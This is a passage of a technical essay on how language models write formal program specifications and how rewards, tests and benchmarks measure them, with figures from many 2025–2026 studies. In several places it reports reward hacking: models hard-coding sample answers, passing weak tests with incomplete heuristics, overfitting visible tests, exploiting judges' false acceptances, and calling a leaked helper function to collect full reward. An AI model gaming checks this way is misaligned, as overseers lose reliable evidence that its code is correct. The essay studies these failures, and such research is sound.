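Hidden tests catch most copied answers in code. In *X-Coder* (2026), a manual check of 700 programs found 60 that hard-coded sample answers or returned another fixed guess, and 59 of these failed every hidden test. But hidden tests can miss subtler shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which Claude Code used an incomplete heuristic that passed both the visible and hidden tests because the tests covered the problem poorly.

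Zhao and colleagues score the same program on two sets of tests, whereas Wang and colleagues ask the model for a new specification with a different prompt. Tests in the prompt can also help legitimately by clarifying an ambiguous description. General-purpose models without this training gained from them too. Claude Opus 5 rose from 77.8% to 86.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 42.1% to 85.1%, a larger gap than that of the model trained without judges. A large gap alone therefore doesn't prove that a model copies tests.

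The change over time is more convincing. Between steps 125 and 150, the score with tests rose by 6.3 points while the score without them fell by 11.9. If the model had only become better at using tests to understand a problem, the score without tests shouldn't have fallen. Together with the sharp rise in tautological specifications, this is good evidence of overfitting to the visible tests.

With the full recipe, the score without tests never fell from one step in the table to the next. But it rose by only 0.3 points in the second half of training, while the pass rate on AuXSpec-Test rose by almost 12 points. Some of the later improvement may have come from better use of the visible tests, or from learning what the judges accept. The 27-billion-parameter model finally scored 84.5% without tests and 91.9% with them, a slightly smaller gap than Claude Opus 5's.

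### When the tests are wrong

Wang and colleagues fix the tests before anyone writes a specification, so nobody can change a test to suit a faulty specification. However, if a test is wrong, people may have to change the specification to match it.

While the dataset was being built, candidate specifications for five problems failed only because they allowed an input that the tests marked as invalid. The input was actually valid for four of the five problems, but the repair step narrowed the precondition to exclude it in all five. The pipeline had a procedure for replacing wrong tests, but it treated tests as correct by default and never replaced any.

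The count of five problems out of about 3,000 includes only cases where a specification initially disagreed with the test. The model that wrote the specifications could see the tests, so it may have followed other wrong tests from the start.

Excluding a valid input makes a specification weaker, because programs may then do anything on that input, while labelling a correct output as incorrect makes the specification stronger. A language model proposes the incorrect outputs, and the pipeline accepts any that differ from one reference solution's output in more than the order of elements. Like SpecRL's negative tests, this check treats most alternative answers as wrong.

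The exception for reordered answers protects requests that leave the order open, such as listing the distinct words of a text. It doesn't protect the running example, where positions 0 and 2 are both correct for [5,2,5]. It also weakens the tests for sorting problems, because it excludes the obvious incorrect output, a list with the right elements in the wrong order.

Labelling a correct answer as incorrect would be especially harmful under the staged reward, because the reward applies the tests first and the quality judge can't correct the error. Suppose Ann's request for the position of a largest element came with a test in which position 2 was labelled incorrect for [5,2,5]. The faithful specification would fail this test and earn 0.2. The first-position specification would pass it, and would still earn 0.4 if the judge recognised that it rejects a correct answer.

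*X-Coder* estimates that 5.27% of its test labels are wrong, but points out that all the candidates for a problem face the same tests. An error that lowers every score equally partly cancels when training compares the candidates with one another. An error that depends on the solution doesn't cancel. The test for Ann has this kind of error, because it penalises the faithful specification and not the overspecified one.

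Wang and colleagues avoid most such errors by leaving out problems with several correct answers. When they took further training problems from contest sites, this rule excluded 184 of the 4,314 they considered from Codeforces. For a separate experiment on ICPC-Eval, a benchmark of 118 problems from university programming contests, they excluded 28 because solutions to them can't be checked against a fixed expected output.

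These exclusions make the tests more reliable, but they remove the problems on which a model is most likely to overspecify. A model trained on problems with one correct answer gets no practice leaving a choice open, and its scores are weak evidence of whether it would do so for Ann.

### What the judges missed

The same judges determine the reward and the scores on AuXSpec-Test, so if a model learns to write faulty specifications that the judges accept, both go up. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites two studies in which models trained against judges without reference answers learned to exploit the judges' false acceptances.

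Two experts therefore reviewed 100 accepted specifications, 50 from each trained model, without knowing the judges' verdicts or which model had written each specification. They confirmed 90 of them, 43 from the larger model and 47 from the smaller one. They agreed on all 20 specifications that both reviewed.

All ten errors were in preconditions, and each precondition allowed inputs that the problem rules out. Three did not guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer, and others did not limit values or the structure of the input. Wang and colleagues note that the postconditions are correct on every input the problem allows. But the weak preconditions still make the specifications overspecified. For example, a program that stores its answer in 32 bits can be correct for the original problem and fail the generated specification.

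The reward did little to prevent this error. The quality judge's instructions left input restrictions to the precondition. Only a few tests checked the precondition, and no judge compared it with the problem's stated limits.

The experts found no faulty postcondition in their sample of 100, which is encouraging but still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Before the review, Wang and colleagues had also run each specification on randomly generated inputs to see whether it rejected the reference solution's output. A specification that accepts only the tested answers should fail this check on the first new input. However, the check again compares each specification with only one program.

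Human reviewers miss errors too. One of the dataset's own specifications lacked a pair of parentheses in the condition that two statements agree for every i below n. Lean therefore grouped the symbols differently from how a person would read them, and the postcondition rejected every output. The specification had passed a human review and the tests, which run only the executable form. Wang and colleagues found the mistake only when they tried to prove a theorem about the specification.

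### Copied tests and rejected alternatives

The AuXSpec experiments show that a model can overfit to its visible tests, but they don't measure how often its specifications reject other correct programs. Testing on new inputs exposes a copied list of answers, because the list doesn't cover those inputs. But it doesn't expose the first-position postcondition if the expected outputs all come from the left-to-right scan.

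*SpecGuardBench* (2026) similarly criticises existing benchmarks for generated tests and specifications. Most define correct behaviour by one implementation, or by tests derived from it, and so miss specifications that overfit that implementation. For Ann's request, one test would expose the first-position postcondition if it listed position 2 as a correct answer for [5,2,5].

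## Specifications that copy a program's method or its mistakes

A specification can handle every new input correctly and still be little more than a copy of a program. Copying the program's method gives the solution away to whoever writes the code, and copying its mistakes lets the verifier accept code that does the wrong thing.

### Specification leakage

Specification leakage, where the postcondition gives away the code, can leave almost nothing to prove. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, give an example from the *VERINA* benchmark. The task is to count the numbers in an array that are below a threshold. Let C stand for this Lean expression:

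```
numbers.foldl (fun count n =>
  if n < threshold then count + 1 else count) 0
```

It goes through the array with a count that starts at 0 and adds 1 for each number below the threshold. The postcondition is `result - C = 0 ∧ C - result = 0`, which is equivalent to `result = C`. It needs both halves because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0.

The model's program returns C, so Lean only has to prove that C − C = 0. If the postcondition had been `result = C`, Lean would only have to prove that C = C, which is true by reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself.

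The task has one right answer per input, so this postcondition rejects no correct program. But the proof no longer checks the algorithm. If the specification's author had typed `<=` instead of `<`, a program copied from it would contain the same mistake and still verify. Leakage also makes benchmark scores hard to interpret. Gloeckle and colleagues say that it is common in *VERINA*, and that it is therefore unclear how much a reported score of 96.8% reflects progress in writing code.

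### Hiding the algorithm

One response is to write specifications that Lean can't run. In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for 161 tasks from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Each of these specifications, which they call non-computable, states logical conditions on the answer, so it should contain no working code to copy.

The specification for Fibonacci numbers defines a relation between n and the nth number through three rules: the first number is 0, the second is 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. Lean can't run the relation, but Gloeckle and colleagues point out that a model can easily turn the rules back into a recursive function. The specification for adding two integers x and y uses subtraction to obscure the answer, requiring `res - x - y = 0`.

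Rewriting a specification in this way can also weaken it. One task asks whether a list is a palindrome whose sum is at most w. The leaky specification said that the answer is true exactly when both conditions hold, and GPT-4o copied them into its program. As printed, the replacement has four parts:

- If the answer is true, the list is a palindrome.
- If the answer is true, the sum is at most w.
- If the list is not a palindrome, the answer is false.
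- If the sum is more than w, the answer is false.

The last two parts only restate the first two. The specification never requires the answer to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies it. The leaky version would have rejected that program.

Non-computable specifications are also slow to write. They took an average of 25 minutes each, plus 15 minutes of review, and some took over an hour. Even so, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found arguable errors in 80 of the 161, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Of those 80, 48 had a recurring mistake in how a condition was written in Lean. Fifteen, for instance, used "P and Q" where "if P, then Q" was meant, which rejects every output on inputs where P is false. The audit has no comparison group of computable specifications, so we can't tell from it how many of these errors came from avoiding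 leakage.

### Restricting the code instead

Gloeckle and colleagues leave the specification unchanged and require the program to be imperative, meaning that it uses loops and variables that change. For the counting task, the model has to write a loop and find an invariant that relates its counter to C for the part of the array already visited. A language model judge enforces the rule. Invariants may use functions such as `foldl`, but the program itself may use only constant-time library operations.

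GPT-5 agents solved 75.1% of the *VERINA* tasks without the judge and 51.9% with it. A manual review found that the programs produced with the judge were properly imperative. Many solutions from the runs without it had been thin wrappers around a functional computation.

This approach relies on the judge, and it imposes a programming style the user may not care about. It also does nothing about errors in the specification. If C is wrong, the agent will prove that its loop computes the same wrong number. In longer runs, all but one of the models tested proved that 12 of *VERINA*'s specifications reject every output for some valid input, so no program can satisfy them.

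*P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a related check. An agent must reject a planned program if it doesn't use the algorithm or meet the running time that the task requires. For example, a linear scan of a sorted array is easier to verify than a binary search and returns the same kind of answer, so the postcondition alone can't rule it out. The check only helps when the task states such a requirement.

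### A model that called the answer

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* shows what a model may do with a leaky specification during training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 618 Dafny tasks that came with specifications, and it wrote only the code. The reward was 1 if the program verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if the model changed the specification. The average reward on 265 separate validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

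One of those tasks, called Farm-area, included this helper function and postcondition:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
```

The model's entire solution was `result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);`, which verifies and earns the full reward. Since the program and the specification use the same function, they cannot disagree on any input. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes the same problem in software for comparing satellite catalogues, where two checking procedures imported the same table of constants, so neither could reveal an error in it. Declaring `RemainingFarmArea` as `ghost` in Dafny would reserve it for specifications and proofs, but the model could still copy the formula into its code.

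The thesis inspected outputs for only five validation tasks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from leakage. In another of the five, the postcondition was instead too weak. It required only a non-negative result, and the model returned 0.

A second run used a filtered set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each specification for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty, and 1,149 of 2,334 tasks passed. The reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. But the filter also removed weak and easy specifications, and the tasks came from a wider range of sources, so the difference between the runs doesn't measure the effect of leakage.

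### When the algorithm belongs in the specification

Farm-area is a debatable example because the answer is a one-line formula. Almost any direct specification would contain that formula or an equivalent such as (a − 1)(b − 1), and the program has little algorithm for the specification to leave out.

MD5, a function that turns a file into a short fingerprint, is a clearer case. Its standard defines the fingerprint by the steps that compute it, and no simpler property identifies the correct fingerprint. Thakur and colleagues left MD5 out of their benchmark partly for this reason and partly because they couldn't find a popular hashing library for Lean. The Fibonacci numbers are similar, since their usual definition is a recursive procedure.

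Penalizing all functional definitions would be a mistake in these cases because it would encourage a model to disguise a clear definition, for example by using subtraction to specify addition. *AuXSpec* avoids this for tasks with prescribed formulas by exempting them from its tautology check.

### When the program is wrong

A program's mistakes never belong in its specification. Suppose the loop in the running example has the condition `i < a.Length - 1`, so the scan never checks the last element. On [2,5,7] it returns 1, although the largest element is at position 2. Here are three postconditions that a model might write after seeing this program:

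```
// faithful: does not verify
ensures 0 <= p < a.Length
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[p]

// weak: verifies
ensures 0 <= p < a.Length

// copies the mistake: verifies with suitable invariants
ensures 0 <= p < a.Length
ensures a.Length > 1 ==> p < a.Length - 1
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length - 1 ==> a[k] <= a[p]
```

On [2,5,7], the last postcondition requires the wrong answer. Only the faithful postcondition exposes the bug, by failing to verify.

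In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models write specifications when given an incorrect program. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received the problem description and an incorrect program, without being told that it was incorrect. The models wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C checked them.

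To classify the specifications, Wang, Chen and colleagues also turned them into run-time checks and ran each program on up to 40 contest tests. They then applied these rules:

| Label | Frama-C proof | Results of the run-time checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fails | Accept less than 60% of the program's wrong results |
| Wrong | Fails | Accept at least 60% of its wrong results |
| Weak | Succeeds | Accept at least 60% of its wrong results and reject at most 10% of its right ones |
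| Misled | Succeeds | Accept less than 60% of its wrong results or reject more than 10% of its right ones |

A fifth label, "other", covers cases where too few tests ran or too many timed out. These are the results for the 903 incorrect programs, with percentages of the specifications that had valid syntax:

| Model | Valid syntax | Correct | Wrong | Misled | Weak | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
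| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 (45.3%) | 103 (21.0%) | 48 (9.8%) | 35 (7.1%) | 82 (16.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 (32.3%) | 156 (21.5%) | 27 (3.7%) | 6 (0.8%) | 303 (41.7%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 (42.7%) | 109 (21.2%) | 36 (7.0%) | 33 (6.4%) | 116 (22.6%) |

Each model wrote specifications labelled correct for only about a quarter of the 903 programs. Of the 185 specifications that wrongly let a program pass, 111 were "misled", meaning they followed the faulty program, and 74 were "weak", meaning they were too weak to expose the fault. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to make the first kind of error.

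The low rates of misled specifications may partly reflect how hard the proofs are. Only 193 of the 903 programs had no loops, but they accounted for 76 of the 111 misled specifications. A specification counts as misled only if it verifies, and few specifications for programs with loops verified. Models that are better at proofs could therefore produce more misled specifications, unless they also get better at following the description.

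The rule for labelling a specification "correct" does not require it to accept right results. A postcondition of `\false` would fail verification and reject every wrong result, so it would count as correct. Some of the specifications labelled correct may therefore be overspecified.

The rule for separating "misled" from "weak" is also doubtful, because the tests run the same program that Frama-C has verified. Barring differences between the tools, a verified program can violate its specification only on test inputs outside the precondition. The copied mistake in the running example would pass every test, so the rule would label it weak instead of misled. Human review supports the conclusion better. Reviewers found 48 of 150 specifications misled and 27 weak, although their labels agreed only moderately with the automatic ones.

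### Reading the requirement before the code

An obvious remedy is to have the model work out what the program should do before it sees the code. When Wang, Chen and colleagues tried this, the model first derived the expected precondition and postcondition from the description alone, then used the program to write the full specification. In a longer version, it also revised the specification for up to three rounds, using feedback from Frama-C and a judging model that could accept a specification even if verification failed.

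Across the three models, the basic prompt produced 676 correct specifications in 2,709 attempts on incorrect programs. The two-stage method produced 680, so separating the steps made almost no difference. Revision raised the total to 799, but GPT-5.5's count fell from 256 to 251.

Most of the gain from revision came from fixing syntax. The number of specifications with valid syntax rose from 1,730 to 2,205, while the share of them labelled correct fell from 39% to 36%. The experiment also doesn't test specifications written fully separately from the program, because the model could see the program in the second stage and revise its specification.

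The results for correct programs suggest why models rely on the code. The models produced specifications that verified in 22.7% of attempts when given only the program, 18.5% when given the program and the description, and 9.3% when given the description and only the function's signature.

In one problem, the description defines a diamond-shaped pattern of cells, in which each size is made by adding all the cells next to the previous size. The program computes the number of cells at size n directly, as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. When it was also given the description, it defined the number recursively, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the recursion and the formula agree. A verification gate would therefore reward the copied formula and reject the recursive definition, which is closer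 to the request. The copied specification also allows n = 0, a case the description doesn't cover, and requires the program to return 1 for it.

### One misunderstanding in both

If the same model writes the specification and the program, a match between them is weak evidence that either one fits the request. Suppose a model misreads Ann's request as asking for the position of a smallest element. It writes a postcondition for that position and a scan that finds it. Dafny verifies that the program meets the specification, but both contain the same misunderstanding.

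In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) describe this problem for programs and tests. They compare it to Knight and Leveson's classic experiment, in which separately developed versions of a program tended to fail on the same inputs.

Errors can spread from whichever is written first, the code or the specification, to the other. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) generates the code first and then writes the specification from the request and the code, so a bug in the code can end up in the specification. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) writes the specification first and freezes it. This prevents the specification from copying the code, but a misreading of the request in the frozen specification carries over to the program.

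Sosso and colleagues provide some figures. They had agents write a specification for each CLEVER task, then write a program and prove that it met that specification. Separately, the agents compared each specification with the reference and judged whether it was a reasonable reading of the task. With the more detailed of two prompts, the results for 161 tasks were:

| Model | Program proved against its own specification | Specification also judged valid |
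|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 148 | 145 |
| GPT-5.4 | 142 | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 119 | 95 |

The gap ranges from 2% of the proved programs for Claude to 20% for Kimi. It may overstate the number of bad specifications, since a specification was also left out of the second column if the agent failed to complete the comparison. It may also understate the number, because agents judged validity themselves and could have repeated their misreadings. Writing the program exposed a few contradictory specifications that the comparison had missed.

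Generating more specifications and taking the most common one doesn't solve the problem. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 specifications of a task to find the last position in an array where the value drops, or return −1 if it never does. Eight shared the same error, allowing −1 for every array, and only five were correct, so a vote would choose the wrong specification.

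Using a verifier that hasn't seen the builder's work may help more than using a different model. In Sion and April's experiment, such a verifier detected more of 46 deliberately inserted faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from another provider didn't improve detection further. However, the original programs were correct, so the experiment mainly measured gaps in the tests rather than shared misunderstandings.

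Evidence from outside the model's work can expose an error repeated throughout that work. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) audited a restaurant's payment software. The tests used an emulator, which imitated the payment company's service. Both the software and the emulator misread the format of the company's responses, so the audit couldn't detect the error. One experiment on the company's real test system showed that a recovery procedure could never run.

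### What a strength reward would add

These studies of misled specifications and shared errors used prompted models. The Farm-area model was trained, but its specifications were fixed and its reward did not include specification strength. None of this evidence shows that rewarding strength makes models copy mistakes.

The strongest-postcondition argument does predict it, because the strongest specification that verifies for a faulty program includes the fault. SpecRL's reward shows how this would work for the faulty scan. Suppose the negative tests pair [2,5,7] with 0, 2 and 7, none of which the scan returns:

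| Postcondition | Reward for verification only | SpecRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Copies the mistake | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The verification gate already penalises the faithful postcondition. The strength reward then scores a specification that copies the program's mistake higher than a weak one, partly because the negative tests include the right answer, 2. On faulty programs, training with this reward should therefore replace weak specifications with ones that copy the program's mistakes.

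How much this matters depends on how many training programs are faulty. The programs used for Re:Form and SpecRL verify against their reference specifications, but a buggy program can still verify against a weak reference, as `LastPosition` did. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving models faulty programs with known requests and counting how often the models' specifications require the wrong answer, before and after training with a strength reward.

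## How often correct behaviour is rejected, and what it costs

In their experiments with strength rewards, *Re:Form* and SpecRL didn't count how many other correct programs the trained models' specifications reject. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks that test whether specifications accept correct behaviour and reject incorrect behaviour. Most of these specifications come from models that researchers prompted but did not train for strength.

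### Four tests of a specification

In 2024, Madeline Endres and colleagues had language models write postconditions for Python functions as `assert` statements. They checked whether each assertion held for a correct program on a set of tests, and whether it failed for deliberately broken versions of that program. Lahiri checked Dafny specifications for the same two properties that year. Both called a postcondition "complete" if it rejected wrong behaviour, which is the opposite of how Agarwal and colleagues use the word.

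Neither method judged preconditions, and Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, give an example of what that misses. A function should return the largest prime factor of n, where n is greater than 1 and not prime. One postcondition from the 2024 experiments required only that the result be a prime factor of n, and it passed all the tests. But when they ran CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break an assertion, it reported a bug at n = 1, although the program was correct. The specification was weak because it allowed any prime factor, and overspecified because it covered an input that the task excluded.

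Later benchmarks therefore test both conditions:

| Test | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Precondition accepts it | Weakness: a program may do anything on this input |
| Invalid input | Precondition rejects it | Overspecification, if the postcondition demands something there |
| Correct output for a valid input | Postcondition accepts it | Overspecification |
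| Wrong output for a valid input | Postcondition rejects it | Weakness |

The wording in the papers can be confusing because a stronger precondition excludes more inputs, which makes the specification as a whole weaker. *Spec-Harness* describes a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A model's precondition for this method excluded `+`, and the paper calls that precondition too strong.

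A benchmark can test a specification by translating it into ordinary code and running it, or by using a verifier to prove the verdict. *Spec-Harness*, which grades specifications of Java methods, uses a verifier. It replaces the method's body with a stub that fixes one input and one output, then tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that it rejects the pair. If neither proof succeeds, the test doesn't count. Agarwal and colleagues try a proof first and run the specification if the proof is inconclusive.

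A third method uses a verifier to compare the specification with a reference specification on all inputs, so it needs no individual tests. *VERINA* combines such proofs with tests.

A specification can score highly on outputs even if its precondition is unusable. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports separately how many correct outputs a postcondition accepts, how many wrong outputs it rejects and how many required inputs the precondition accepts. The researchers wrote one specification by hand that scored 100% on both output measures and 0% on required inputs. This proves that such specifications are possible, but they don't claim that models often write them.

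### Contest problems with more than one answer

*Verus-SpecGym* is the best test of whether specifications written by models allow other correct programs, because its correct outputs come from many people's programs. Agarwal and colleagues took 581 problems from Codeforces. A model receives the problem statement and three sample tests that a good specification should accept, and writes a specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Each problem's hidden tests include, on average, 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

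Many of these tests come from "hacks", in which one contestant submits an input designed to break another's program. If Codeforces rules the input invalid, it becomes an invalid-input test. Otherwise, the attacked program's output becomes a correct or a wrong example, depending on the verdict of the site's checker.

The checker matters when an input has more than one correct output, which happens in 92 of the 581 problems. In problem 1027C, a program must pick, from each of several lists of sticks, the four that form the best rectangle, and it may print their lengths in any order. The best rectangles for the three lists in the sample input have sides 2 and 7, 1 and 2, and 5 and 5. Their lengths can be printed in 6, 6 and 1 different orders, so there are 6 × 6 × 1 = 36 correct outputs, and the problem statement shows only one.

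These are the results for the three strongest models tested, all of which newer models have since overtaken:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications that pass every test | 77.8% | 57.8% | 51.1% |
| Specifications that accept everything they should | 82.4% | 76.6% | 58.7% |
| Valid inputs accepted | 92.6% | 91.0% | 70.5% |
| Invalid inputs rejected | 90.9% | 82.6% | 67.1% |
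| Correct outputs accepted | 89.2% | 87.8% | 65.8% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 89.1% | 76.6% | 65.5% |

These scores can't be read directly as rates of weakness and overspecification, because a specification that doesn't compile fails every kind of test. Agarwal and colleagues report that 54 of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications (9.3%) didn't compile. Subtracting 9.3 percentage points from each of its failure rates leaves about 14% for accepting wrong outputs, 8% for accepting invalid inputs, 3% for rejecting correct outputs and almost nothing for rejecting valid inputs. This correction is rough, but it suggests that weak postconditions were this model's most common fault, and that postconditions caused more overspecification than preconditions did.

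A missing precondition can make a specification impossible to satisfy. In problem 1028C, the input is a list of n rectangles, and the program must find a point that lies in at least n − 1 of them. The problem guarantees that such a point exists, but GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini both left this guarantee out of the precondition. One test has three rectangles, no two of which overlap. No program can satisfy a specification that covers this input and still requires a point in two rectangles.

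In problem 2074D, the postcondition itself was wrong. The task is to count the points with whole-number coordinates that lie in at least one of several circles, all centred on the x-axis. Gemini's specification computed the count by cutting the circles into horizontal intervals, sorting them, merging those that overlapped and adding up their lengths. A mistake somewhere in this computation made the specification reject the correct answer, 13, for a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and one of radius 1 centred at 1.

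Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a specification for the same problem that passed every test. The specification counts 2h + 1 points at each x, where h is the height of the tallest circle there, because the covered points run from −h to h.

The specification for 2074D rejects 13, the only right answer, so it rejects every correct program, whereas the first-position postcondition in the running example rejects only some. The 2074D specification would therefore fail a verification gate if the given program was correct. Agarwal and colleagues don't say how many of the rejected outputs were of each kind.

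They also tested whether a language model could replace the tests. GPT-5.3-Codex judged those of its own specifications that compiled. It accepted 49 of the 191 that had failed a test, or 26%, and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed them all. The results don't show how many of those 49 were weak and how many were overspecified. Because the model was judging its own work, a misreading of the problem could have affected both the specification and the verdict.

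Finding overspecified postconditions takes more tests than finding the other faults. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how often a smaller set of tests would have exposed a specification that failed the full set. For most kinds of test, a few dozen were nearly enough. For correct outputs, some models' failures kept appearing until there were about 50 to 75.

Most benchmarks have far fewer examples. *VERINA* has 189 tasks, with a median of 5 correct examples and 12 negative ones per task, the latter made by altering the correct ones. The best model on it at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote specifications that met both criteria for 52.3% of the tasks. *AuXSpec*'s larger model later reached 84.5%. Both scores combine the two criteria, so we can't tell from them how many of the failed specifications were too strong.

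### Why tests from one program miss it

Most benchmarks get their correct outputs by running a single program. In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues measured what such tests miss. They started with specifications that Verus had proved equivalent to a reference, then made each one slightly stronger or weaker. They kept a variant only if the program still verified against it, and ran their tests on the 943 that remained:

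| Change | Effect on the specification | Variants | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes more inputs | Weaker | 394 | 391 |
| Postcondition allows more outputs | Weaker | 415 | 334 |
| Precondition admits more inputs | Stronger | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition allows fewer outputs | Stronger | 72 | 0 |

The zero follows from the design. If a program verifies against a postcondition, all its outputs satisfy that postcondition, so no test made from those outputs can fail. The outputs came from a reference program, and Wang and colleagues assume that the program in each variant behaves the same way. This is reasonable because both programs meet equivalent specifications, but it may not hold where those specifications allow more than one output.

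The same goes for a reward with a verification gate if its acceptance tests come from the given program.

*Spec-Harness* has this problem in both directions. It creates wrong outputs by altering the program's own output. For whole numbers, it adds or subtracts 1 or 2, or substitutes 0. On [5,2,5], the left-to-right scan returns 0, so the wrong outputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2. But 2 is also a correct answer, because position 2 holds a largest element. A postcondition that requires only the position of a largest element therefore rejects three of the four, or 75%, which is exactly the paper's main threshold. A postcondition that requires the first such position rejects all four.

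The paper applied its tests to 14,934 Java specifications that had passed a verifier. Language models wrote most of them, and two older tools wrote the rest. Of these specifications, 65.2% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs, 40.1% rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones, and only 35.6% did both.

The other 34.8% were not necessarily overspecified, because 25.7% scored zero on everything for having no postcondition or because the model changed the code. That leaves at most 9.1% that missed the acceptance threshold because of what they required. Even these probably don't reject the program's real outputs, since the verifier had proved that the program satisfies them. The paper mentions several technical causes of low scores, including how the verifier treats overflow and arrays that a method changes in place. Subtracting the same 25.7% leaves about 34% that missed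 the rejection threshold, which is better evidence of weakness.

Instead of acceptance tests, Richter and Wehrheim use a verifier to prove that every input the generated precondition allows is valid and that the reference program's output for it satisfies the postcondition. This catches the n = 1 error because the proof also covers untested inputs. But they define any program that differs from the reference on a valid input as buggy, so the proof can't reveal an unrequested first-position condition either.

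### Comparisons with a reference specification

A reference specification can allow outputs that the reference program never returns, so comparing another specification with it can expose overspecification that tests from one program miss. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for 7,081 specifications that Verus had accepted. Five models had written them for 762 Rust functions, using four systems.

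Verus proved that 55.2% of the specifications accepted everything the reference accepted, and that 69.4% allowed nothing the reference forbade. Both proofs succeeded for 46.8%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that overspecification was more common than weakness, since the proof ruling it out failed in 44.8% of cases, compared with 30.6% for weakness.

However, Verus may have failed to find some proofs that exist. Wang and colleagues also compared postconditions on all inputs, including ones the preconditions exclude, so a difference that affects no valid input can count as a failure. A more reliable sign of extra strength is that Verus proved 1,599 specifications, or 22.6%, to be at least as strong as their reference but couldn't prove the reverse. Only 599, or 8.5%, had the opposite result.

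A specification that really is stronger than the reference may still be justified, because the reference can be too weak. For example, one function returns the smallest element of an array. Its reference required the result to be no larger than any element, but didn't require it to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications, from five models, included the missing requirement. After Wang and colleagues added it to the reference, 10 of the 11 proved equivalent to the reference.

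They then reviewed 61 references that looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36, of which 20 were missing guarantees. The reviewers compared each reference with its program, not with a request, so they could have counted a deliberate choice as a missing guarantee. A strength reward can lead to the same mistake. The specifications in the 22.6% are best read as candidates for overspecification, an unknown share of which improve on their reference.

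In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, people made the comparison. Four of the 110 specifications were faulty, all of them overspecified, one in its postcondition and three in their preconditions. The models had seen the code, a description and tests, and could revise their work when a test failed.

The errors were so one-sided because of how the tests work. Dafny tries to prove each test from the specification alone, and anything that can be proved from a weaker specification can also be proved from a stronger one. The tests therefore catch weak specifications but not overspecified ones.

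The overly strong postcondition was for `LinearSearch`, which should return any position of a value in an array. For the value 3 in [3,2,1,3], the ordinary test asserts that the result is 0 or 3. The generated specification passed this test even though it required the first position. The researchers exposed the problem with a second test that should fail, which asserts that the result is 0. If Dafny can prove this assertion, the specification has excluded position 3, which is also correct.

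One case in 110 understates how often models add such conditions when they have the opportunity. The collection includes 22 programs that check whether something is true, 21 that transform a list element by element and 9 that do a calculation. Tasks like these normally have only one right answer, so a correct program can't fail an otherwise accurate specification by giving a different one.

### Postconditions that the original program fails

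A model that doesn't have to prove its postcondition can also write one that the original program violates. Zhang and Zhai tested this on 420 Python and Java methods from real software projects. They call a set of postconditions "correct" if the original method satisfies it in all the project's tests, and "complete" if it is correct and every defective version of the method violates it.

| Model | Correct | Correct and complete | Correct sets that missed a defect |
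|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 67% |

The last column measures weakness fairly directly, except that a few of the defective versions turn out to be correct. The share of incorrect sets is a poor measure of overspecification. Zhang and Zhai found that 54% of the 50 incorrect sets they examined from these two models failed because the model had misused the specification language. In Java, a common mistake was to refer to the state before a call through a variable that didn't exist yet. Adding a short guide to the language raised Claude's rate of correct sets from 62.9% to 81.4%.

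Another 34% of the sample required behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported, which Zhang and Zhai call "semantic overreach". If that share holds for all the incorrect sets from the two models, about 15% of all the sets they wrote were overspecified in this sense. Because the sample had only 50 examples, the true figure could plausibly be from 10% to 22%.

Training with a verification gate should remove most of these errors, since the given program fails the postconditions. But the 15% doesn't include requirements that the original method happens to satisfy, which are the ones a gated strength reward encourages.

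### From prompted models to trained ones

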